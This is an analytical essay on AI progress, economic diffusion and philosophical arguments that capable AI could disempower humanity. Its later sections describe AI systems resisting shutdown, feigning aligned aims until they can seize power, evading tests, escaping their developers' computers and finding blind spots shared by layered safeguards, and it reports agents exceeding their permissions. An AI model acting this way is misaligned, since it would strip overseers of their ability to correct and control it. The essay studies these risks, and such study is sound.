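In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and leave them dependent on it. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that its intelligence would then grow as fast as this idea requires.

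One of Thorstad's examples is a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts such growth needs very strong evidence, and that a period of fast growth is not enough. For example, a 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth had fitted that kind of curve for decades before it slowed.

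He also argues that good ideas become harder to find in almost every field. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Computer chips doubled in capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, so the industry had to spend vastly more on research to keep up the pace.

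The chip example supports Thorstad's argument less than it seems to. Falling productivity shows that q is above zero, but an explosion depends on whether q is larger than p. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. If research effort rose eighteenfold to make up for the falling productivity, each doubling took only about 14 percent more effort than the one before, which puts p/q at around 5. If every doubling of chip capacity had also doubled research effort, progress would have accelerated sharply. That did not happen because people did most of the research, and the number of researchers did not double each time chip capacity did.

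Thorstad's argument about sustained growth is harder to answer. A single estimate of p/q describes current conditions, but his opponents' case depends on those conditions lasting while AI improves by many orders of magnitude. He could accept that AI research is speeding up this year and still expect it to level off. However, AI systems might not need anything like an explosion to dominate. Even the slowing case in the table produces a thousandfold gain in efficiency, and nobody knows how large an advantage AI systems would need to overpower or displace human institutions.

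### What the November data change

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, came seven weeks after Cunningham and colleagues' paper. It doesn't contradict their conclusion, because a loop below the threshold also speeds things up. Suppose that p equals q, and that each 1 percent of software progress adds half a percent to research effort. That brings another half a percent of progress, which adds a quarter of a percent, and so on:

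1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

If staff and computing power keep growing as before, progress settles at twice its old pace. A feedback loop strong enough to keep accelerating progress would also double the pace at some point. The two cases could be told apart later, by whether the pace levelled off or kept rising without faster growth in staff or computing power.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, responded the next day in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The growth models are used to estimate whether it will compound. Cotra also notes that Anthropic had just stated, in the filing for its share sale, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. That threshold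 is a doubling of pace, so meeting it would not show that the loop sustains itself.

The speed-up surprised Ryan Greenblatt, an experienced modeller who helped Cotra with her modelling. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Thorstad's paper is from 2024, and he recorded his interview with Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, in October 2025, so neither takes the new figures into account.

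In informal polls of Anthropic staff, which The Indian Express also describes, the reported productivity gain doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. This might change Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. If the newer model scores less than about 4.5 index points higher, the gain rose by more than 15 percent per point, which is above the threshold. But METR put little weight on the polls, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

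## Effects on work and the economy so far

However quickly AI models improve, they have to reach hospitals, law firms and ministries before they change how most people work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they expect this to take decades. They compare AI to electricity, a "normal" technology that changed nearly everything but took a long time to do it.

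### Four stages, each with its own limits

Somebody invents a method, a company builds a product with it, people start to use the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it. People often talk as if these were one event. Narayanan, in a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, gives each stage its own obstacles and its own kind of evidence:

| Stage | Example | What slows it down | Evidence |
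|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Researchers crowding into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Product | A code editor with AI | Unreliable results, and the work of fitting a model to a real job | Trials with and without the tool |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning new habits, worries about safety | Surveys |
| Reorganisation | Software tailored to each person | Changes to firms, laws and norms | Economic statistics |

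For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little effect on measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from just switching to electricity. The big gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Each industry had to learn how to make these changes by experiment.

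Safety concerns also slow the adoption of AI. The company Epic built a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That is an excellent clue in old records, but it is useless to a tool meant to warn doctors before they start treatment.

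Products also improve through use, which can take a long time. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could put a car into harder traffic only after it had proved safe in easier traffic. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it on the job, one organisation at a time.

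A product can have a high adoption rate even if people use it little. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study behind these figures estimated a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of hours in each case. Even if AI had doubled output in every hour people used it, the gain would have been at most 3.5 percent. These figures are now two years old and certainly too low for today, but the calculation still applies.

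### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed

Many readers warmed to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on AI as normal technology after GPT-5 disappointed them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view.

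They also argued that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't mean they will use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT got its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

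At that time they wrote little about recursive self-improvement because they thought a system couldn't remove obstacles such as laws and clinical trials by improving its own design. In a footnote, they admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if AI started improving itself.

The qualification in that footnote has since become more prominent. In a July conference lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in November and put measuring progress towards self-improvement first on its agenda. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

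They have not changed their timeline, though. The November statement still says that human and organisational change will set the pace, and in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026) Narayanan again spoke of "decades, not months or years". Their forecast would be undermined if a large industry reorganised itself around AI agents within two or three years, with a visible jump in output.

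### Why AI might spread faster than electricity did

The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, accepts that diffusion is very hard. In *My AI Opinions* he asks how much time would pass between the first AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge jobs and AI actually doing half of them. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He says AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way, and points to the rapid growth in AI companies' revenue. He gives even odds that the gap will be under ten years and a 25 percent chance that it will be under three.

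Forty percent of American adults had adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20 percent for the personal computer within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept the comparison, because a computer cost a lot of money while a chatbot can be free, and computer owners may have spent many more hours using theirs.

Alexander also argues that AI could install itself. A company that wanted computers had to find technicians, security experts and specialist software. A sufficiently capable AI system could do all of that work the day after a company signed the contract, and then train the staff. This would remove much of the adoption stage. It would help less with legal obstacles such as medical licensing and lawsuits, and Alexander considers regulation a very strong reason to expect a longer gap. His counterexample is Waymo's self-driving taxis,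 which he thinks regulators delayed by only about five years.

AI may also matter inside AI labs before it spreads elsewhere. AI companies can use their own systems first, and they need no regulator's permission to let agents write their code. Kwa's disputed estimate is that researchers at Anthropic already get more than twice as much done with AI. Alexander gives even odds that AI will surpass the top human geniuses in most fields within four years of matching ordinary knowledge workers. If his medians are about right, superhuman systems would exist before most offices had finished installing earlier ones.

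Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks come from deployment, not development. That is mostly true of the benefits. It is harder to defend for the risks, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, when nobody had sold those agents to a customer.

### Trials with programmers

Programmers took up AI early and face few regulations, so large effects on work ought to appear among them first.

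METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed jobs they meant to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one, which should have spread easy and hard jobs evenly between the two groups. Jobs took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Yet the developers thought AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

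The trial was small, and its developers knew their projects unusually well, so an AI tool could help them less. METR (2026) reported on a larger trial, begun in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones did more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time (with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new ones took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more), so neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect on speed.

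METR doesn't trust these numbers, because by then many developers were unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save 5 percent of the time on seven of them and 80 percent on the other three, or 27.5 percent overall. If he keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but METR thinks its real estimates are probably biased in the same direction, which would make them a lower bound.

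Another problem was that some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, so nobody could tell how long the job had taken them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The larger speed-up on those tasks gives some support to METR's suspicion, because they are the ones developers would most want to hold back.

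The refusals don't prove that AI now helps a lot, because the developers in the first trial also thought it helped, and they were wrong. Self-reports have the same weakness. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR checked the seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

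So the true effect in early 2026 was probably larger than the trial's 4 to 18 percent and smaller than the survey's threefold speedup, which is a wide range for the best-studied profession in the debate.

### Tests made from paid work

Other studies measure usefulness by giving models jobs that people have been paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, uses tasks that professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own work. Other professionals compare a model's result with a human's without knowing which is which. At launch, they judged the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the human in about 48 percent of cases. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published a month later, uses 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. The best agent at launch produced acceptable work for 2.5 percent of them.

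Both scores are from 2025, so they shouldn't be taken as a measure of today's models. They came from models of the same generation, but the two tests set different kinds of work. A GDPval task comes with a complete brief and the necessary files, and asks for one piece of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet. A freelance project usually needs several kinds of files that fit together, and a client can reject all of it because of one bad part. AI looked close to replacing professionals on GDPval and nowhere near it on the freelance projects.

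Neither test includes finding out what the client wants or taking responsibility for the result, both of which matter a great deal in programming.

### Much more code and a little more software

He and colleagues found a large effect among 802 developers, whose output was 2.09 times its baseline. More output by developers does not necessarily mean more software for everyone else. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, while the number of software releases rose by only 30 percent and downloads did not rise to match.

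Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, cite the same study, which covered 100,000 developers, and report that agents led to eight times as many lines of code. They explain the gap between code and releases by describing software development as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, writing it, and checking it and taking responsibility for it. AI has shrunk the middle layer and left the outer two much as they were.

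A rough calculation supports them. Suppose writing code takes a share c of the work on each release, AI makes that part eight times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Output then rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − c + c/8)

For this to equal 1.3, c has to be about 26 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor cite earlier studies in which developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding, so the figure is plausible. If c is 26 percent, even instant and perfect code would raise output by only about 36 percent, hardly more than AI has achieved already. (Eight times the code isn't quite the same as writing eight times as fast, since agents tend to write longer programs.)

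The argument's weak point is its assumption that the outer layers will stay as they are. Narayanan and Kapoor say competition and accountability protect these layers, rather than limits on what AI can do. Once AI can make a certain decision, every competitor can use it to do the same, so the valuable decisions move to a higher level. People also have to answer for the software, which liability law already requires in many cases and could require in more.

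Firms may not go along with this, because checking agents' work is tiring and expensive, and a company that skips it can undercut one that doesn't. At present, skipping it is very risky. In SWE-chat, a collection of logs volunteered by open-source developers, only 44 percent of the code that agents produced remained in what the developers finally saved. Code that people accepted from an agent with little supervision introduced security holes at nine times the rate of human code. If agents became reliable enough that skipping the check rarely did visible harm, the argument from accountability would depend on laws and professional norms alone.

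### Jobs

Several companies have blamed AI for layoffs, but few of their explanations are convincing. The payments company Block announced 4,000 job cuts in February 2026 and attributed them to AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April after an activist investor demanded savings. Narayanan and Kapoor, who collected these cases, also cite a survey in which 59 percent of American hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than citing a shortage of money.

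Employers seem to cite AI less often when they report layoffs to the authorities. In March 2025 New York State added a box to its compulsory notices of mass layoffs for employers to tick if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had, for 46 of the about 25,000 workers covered by all the notices. Companies may have reasons to leave the box empty even when AI played a part, so the true share of these layoffs involving AI is probably higher than 0.2 percent.

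Layoffs may not show AI's full effect on jobs, because firing experienced people is costly and a firm that needs fewer of them can just hire fewer. Federal Reserve economists estimate that employment of American software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that continued for five years, there would be about 14 percent fewer of these jobs than there would have been otherwise. Their method doesn't count the self-employed, so some of the shortfall may be engineers who started businesses.

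Slower hiring would hurt people at the start of their careers most, and the clearest gap has appeared among them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall. A gap between occupations is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because technology firms that had hired too many people in the pandemic would have cut back on beginners with or without AI.

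Expectations about AI also affect employment. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, 21 percent said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2 percent said they had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. This suggests that managers sometimes reorganise before the technology works, which counts against the view that institutions always lag behind capability but doesn't show that adoption has succeeded.

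### Firms and revenue

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on the same Census question. At that rate, half of all firms would use AI by about 2031. It could happen earlier, because new technologies often spread faster midway through their adoption than at the beginning. But the question counts firms, not how much of their work AI does, so the share includes firms that are far from being run by AI, such as a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot.

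Revenue has grown much faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that it was near $70 billion. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined revenue is around $135 billion a year, roughly 0.1 percent of world economic output.

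The two companies' combined revenue, about a thousandth of the world economy, is very little for a technology that is supposed to transform that economy. But OpenAI's revenue has more than tripled each year, and if the combined revenue tripled four more times, it would reach about $11 trillion, around a tenth of the present world economy. It would be rash to expect that much growth, since customers would have to find uses worth the money, and many of those uses require the slow reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of benefit, because a firm may pay for agents that turn out to be useless, or may get far more value from them than their price.

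### Which routes to domination need diffusion

The economy has changed slowly so far, which is good evidence against humans gradually losing their influence within a few years. Most American firms don't use AI yet, and even programmers, who use it most, still decide what to build and check much of what it produces. For the loss of influence to become irreversible that soon, institutions would have to change far faster than they did with electricity or computers.

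However, adoption by the average firm may be a poor measure of AI's power over society. If a few armies, banks and ministries matter much more than other organizations, society could lose control of important decisions while bakeries and dentists carried on as before and national adoption figures barely changed.

The economic data are much less reassuring about a sudden takeover. A system that broke out of its developer's computers could act even if no one had bought it. It would still need computing power, money and some means of acting in the physical world. Diffusion affects how easily it could get these, because a country full of automated factories and robots offers more to seize. Alexander thinks people would probably lose the ability to stop a hostile AI only once superhuman AI had spread widely, or once a much stronger system existed and had spread by some unknown amount. His estimate,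 which he calls hand-wavy, gives even odds that this would happen within ten years of AI becoming able to do most knowledge work.

Slow adoption delays AI from running institutions such as hospitals, but it could also make a takeover easier in one respect, because defences would spread slowly too. If AI finds security holes faster than people can, a hospital that takes five years to install AI-based protection is exposed to attack for those five years.

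Slow diffusion also offers little protection against a government or company that uses obedient AI to overpower everyone else. Such a government or company would have to reorganise only its own forces, and it could order them to adopt the technology.

Economic data such as low productivity growth also can't show that the models themselves are weak. On Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, capability could improve rapidly for years before the statistics changed. Someone who judged electric motors by productivity growth in 1910 would have wrongly concluded that they had little to offer.

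## Arguments from capable AI to human loss of control

Even if developers build AI systems within a few years that plan, persuade and do research better than people, it doesn't follow that those systems would come to run society. Measurements of present systems can't settle whether they would, so philosophers and AI researchers have tried to answer the question by argument, usually with a chain of premises that critics can attack one at a time.

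### Dung's five premises

The philosopher Leonard Dung published one of the most explicit chains in 2024. He argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His model of disempowerment is the position of chimpanzees, whose survival depends on human plans that they can't influence. The premises are:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
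2. If people are able to build it, somebody will.
3. If somebody builds such AI, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If misaligned AI of this kind exists, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The fifth premise is nearly true by definition, because Dung calls an AI system "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried. Everything that might defeat a takeover, such as armies, power cuts or rival AI systems, therefore counts against the first premise. Someone can accept that AI will soon surpass people at most mental work without accepting that premise.

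Dung thinks an AI system could meet this high standard without being superintelligent. It might only need to be better than people at a few skills that bring power, such as hacking, military strategy or persuasion. A company with enough computing power to train such a system could probably also run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, which would never tire and could exchange information almost instantly. And people might choose to put AI in charge of important infrastructure.

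Dung supports the second premise by pointing to financial incentives, military rivalry and the number of organisations that could build the AI. Ideas leak and chips get cheaper, so many organisations can later do what one laboratory can do today. AI is also harder to ban than nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have limited, because AI projects can be smaller and less visible, AI contributes to economic growth, and it frightens people less. A failed takeover might scare people into stopping development, but a system clever enough to attempt one might wait until it could succeed.

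The case for misalignment begins with the difficulty of specifying the right goal and making the system pursue it in situations unlike its training. Developers currently find their mistakes by trial and error, but they might not get to correct a serious mistake in a system that could take over. A system with the wrong aims would also have a reason to behave well until it could take over. Dung thinks it possible but unlikely that developers will learn from weaker systems and then use well-behaved AI to guard against the rest, because this would require alignment to be fairly easy, the lessons to carry over to stronger systems, the first builder to be careful, and its AI to be able to stop everyone else's.

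Dung counts a system as misaligned if it doesn't try to do what its designers want. This definition makes the third premise easy to accept, because a chatbot that flatters its users against its designers' wishes already qualifies. But it makes the fourth premise harder to accept, because a tendency to flatter users gives a system no obvious motive to seize power.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Joseph Carlsmith avoids this ambiguity by making power-seeking part of his premise about alignment. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first released in 2021, deals with AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power would help those plans, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column shows the product of the probabilities up to that point.

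| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
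| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

If we assume that capable AI arrives and that companies want to use it, the first two of Carlsmith's 2021 figures become 100 percent. The remaining four multiply to about 10 percent, which is the implied probability of this kind of catastrophe under those conditions.

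The total depends heavily on the third and fifth premises, which people disagree about most. Raising both from 40 to 80 percent increases the total from 5 to 21 percent, while lowering both to 10 percent reduces it to 0.3 percent. Readers who accept all of Carlsmith's other estimates can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of more than sixty.

Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. Even certainty about the first two premises would have left the estimate slightly below 10 percent, so if he was still multiplying the probabilities of the same six premises, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the other four.

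A common objection is that long multiplications like this one make risks look too small. People tend to give each step a cautious middling figure without taking the earlier steps as given. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controlling AI is either hard or easy, with even odds. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90 percent chance. If it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. Someone who considers each step separately will put it at 50 percent and multiply to 12.5 percent. The correct answer is

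½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 36.5 percent

because the first step's success is a sign that control is hard, which makes the other steps likelier too.

Carlsmith knew of this problem and added an appendix to guard against it. His premises also describe only one route to catastrophe, so a complete estimate would have to add the others. But a person who makes a single overall guess can overlook a doubtful step in a vivid story of disaster, while multiplying probabilities at least forces them to put a number on that step.

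### Why a system might seek power

Dung's fourth premise and Carlsmith's third both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that resources and survival help with almost any goal. In the standard example, a system meant to make paperclips will make more of them if it has more metal, energy and money, and none once it is switched off. So if a system plans well and its goal conflicts with what people want, it has a reason to gain resources and to stop people from interfering. Carlsmith contrasts this with radioactive contamination from a nuclear plant accident, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or outwit the people cleaning it up.

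In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this idea into mathematics. They described an agent that moves between states of a simple world and collects a reward in each. They defined the power of a state, leaving out some scaling, as

power(s) = average over many possible goals of the best result an agent could achieve from s

A state from which an agent can do well at many different goals has high power. Money in the bank is an everyday example.

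Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal assigns values to the four states at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent does best by staying on in three cases out of four. With 99 other states instead of three, that rises to 99 percent. Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind. If the world has the right symmetries, then for any goal, at least half of the goals produced by shuffling its rewards among the states favour the action that keeps more options open. That share grows as the imbalance in options grows.

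The theorems concern agents that choose perfectly, and "most goals" means most of the shuffled ones. Developers don't pick goals by shuffling, and they could train a system to place a high value on accepting shutdown, in which case the number of other states would hardly matter. In the example, staying on also requires no sacrifice and nobody resists, so keeping one's options open there is far easier than overpowering several billion people.

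The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more modest result in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He used decision theory to work out which choices an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to favour. He found that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or allow more choices later, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself. He concluded that these tendencies at best weakly support the expectation of catastrophe. The first could even count against a takeover, since trying to overthrow humanity leaves a great deal to chance.

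In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad, who also wrote the case against an intelligence explosion, argues that the leading power-seeking theorems face five separate challenges. A general difficulty is that even if power would help most agents of some kind, it doesn't follow that real AI systems would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity.

Dung accepts part of this criticism. He agrees that human motives are a mix of drives, some of which restrain ambition, and that an AI system's motives might be mixed too. But he replies that reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise one score, which should make it pursue a final goal single-mindedly. This reply is hard to reconcile with his third premise, which he supports by arguing that training often fails to instil the intended goal. If developers can't rely on training to produce the goal they reward, the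 fact that they reward a single score is a poor guide to how single-minded the finished system will be.

Neither the theorems nor Gallow's analysis shows what training selects for. Training might favour systems that finish long tasks by whatever means work, or systems that stay within their instructions. Developers have to find out by observing trained agents, some of which have already exceeded their permissions.

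### Grace's counterarguments

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace accepts much of the reasoning about powerful maximisers but doubts that it describes the AI systems people will build. She imagines a household robot that runs on a vast number of "if this, then do that" reflexes. It might tidy a house very reliably without ever searching for a cleverer way to make the world tidy. If single-minded maximisers tend to misbehave, customers have a reason to buy something more like this robot, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in surprising ways.

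But companies pay for agents that can plan long jobs and get around obstacles on their own. Carlsmith's argument also requires only a system that plans and understands what power is useful for, not a perfect maximiser. Grace replies in effect that goal pursuit is a matter of degree. Some forces push AI systems towards pursuing goals, and some level of goal pursuit would be dangerous, but nobody has measured how strong those forces are or where that level lies.

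She also questions whether a slightly wrong goal would be disastrous. People's values differ, and most people can live with a future that others have shaped. People who warn about AI often say that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as the dislike of boredom, would ruin the result. Grace compares this to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. Networks that learn to draw faces from examples make small mistakes, but they almost never leave out the nose.

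The comparison works best for a system that produces typical cases. A system that searches for the highest-scoring outcome can end up far from its training examples, where small errors in what it learned about good outcomes may matter much more. Grace also accepts that training might accidentally produce a system that only pretends to share its developers' aims and whose real aims could be almost anything. So her argument is reassuring only if developers can rule out this pretence.

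Takeover also makes sense mainly for a system that cares about the distant future. A player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game has no reason to spend the afternoon gathering resources to play better chess. Businesses rarely need software with hundred-year goals.

Even a patient system has to weigh whether a takeover is worth attempting. Grace remarks that controlling the universe would help her somewhat in finding a romantic partner, but that trying to control it would be a ridiculous way to find one. Suppose a system can achieve 90 percent of its goal by working within the rules, while a takeover would achieve 100 percent if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The system should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. If working within the rules would achieve just 1 percent of its goal, a chance slightly above 1 percent is enough.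 These numbers are invented, but they show why advocates of the argument concentrate on open-ended goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, for which working within the rules will always seem to achieve little compared with a takeover. The example also suggests that AI systems would be safer with modest goals that they can largely achieve with permission.

Many warnings start from the observation that humans rule over other animals because they are more intelligent. Grace thinks this misdescribes where human power comes from. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean because of what other people have discovered, built and organised. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the century's most brilliant mathematicians,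 working on it. By the same reasoning, a machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society. Similarly, Carlsmith concedes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

This objection is strong against stories in which one slightly superhuman machine takes over in a week, but weaker against a million copies working together, because they would amount to a society of their own. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. She expects their influence to be limited instead by what society lets them do. They might have no property, vote or wages, and the money they earned would go to their owners.

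Grace's last objection is that the same argument seems to prove that corporations will destroy the world. They pursue goals that don't match humanity's, they can do things no individual can, and they seek power. They cause real harm, but people mostly keep them in check. One reply is that corporations consist of people, and Carlsmith notes that human abilities limit them and human values guide them in ways that would not apply to a fully non-human organisation. Grace anticipates this reply and asks for the difference to be stated explicitly in the argument. With that added, it becomes an argument about firms and agencies that run with very few people, which don't yet exist on any scale. Despite her objections, she considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she can't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

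### Control from outside the system

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, go further than Grace on the limits that society can set. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They argue that loss of control takes two more steps, in which capable systems acquire great power and then use it against people. Those who fear superintelligence tend to regard the first step as unstoppable and hope that alignment will prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI systems from acquiring the power.

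Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with unaided people. They think the right comparison is with people who have AI tools, and they expect the gap to be small in most fields. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to an extrapolation by the Forecasting Research Institute, language models should match the best human forecasters by about mid-2027. That would come close to refuting the forecasting prediction, but not quite, because the prediction allows the people to work in teams and use simple software. On persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that most tests ask people to change an opinion or give up a small sum, such as a £20 bonus. Success on such tests is poor evidence that AI could persuade people when the stakes are higher, such as getting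 a guard to open a gate.

Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals for controlling AI come mostly from ordinary engineering. For example, a company that uses an AI agent to handle purchases can let it prepare payments but not release large ones, use a simpler program to watch for odd patterns, make every transfer reversible for a day, and cut the agent off automatically if spending passes a limit. None of this requires the agent to share the company's aims. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they conclude that controlling AI without aligning it is possible and does not seem particularly hard.

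Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to want such controls, since a robot that breaks traffic laws or steals when sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible will not get a more responsible job. In self-driving cars, Waymo had a reputation for caution and came out ahead, while Uber was laxer and was forced to sell its unit. But social media companies prospered while arguably neglecting safety, because it is hard to trace a particular harm to a particular feed. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some AI products will be more like social media than like cars. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission when the question is who could overpower whom.

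Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue the opposite in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They hold that a superintelligence would plan around any safeguard people could design. They argue that people can expect to lose to it without being able to describe how, just as a chess player can expect to lose to a much stronger program without knowing which moves will beat him. A first test would catch a robot that steals paperclips, but a system that understands it is being tested can pass every test until it no longer needs to. Developers then have to get the critical step right the first time, with methods they could practise only on weaker systems.

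Chess is a favourable example for this view because it has fixed rules and both sides see the whole board. In the real world, defenders can restrict what an AI system sees and does. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people add almost nothing to a chess program's play, but they attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few other fields. They treat deception as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine the system's internals and use other AI systems as detectors.

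Layered safeguards protect much less if they tend to fail together. If three independent safeguards each stop nine attempts in ten, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all of them. But a capable AI system looks for a method that none of the three was built to catch, rather than trying methods at random. If the safeguards share a blind spot, adding a fourth of the same kind helps very little. The risk also depends on how developers respond when they detect an attempt. If they withdraw the system everywhere after the first one, it gets only one try, but if they patch the fault and carry on, a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt becomes a 63 percent chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts.

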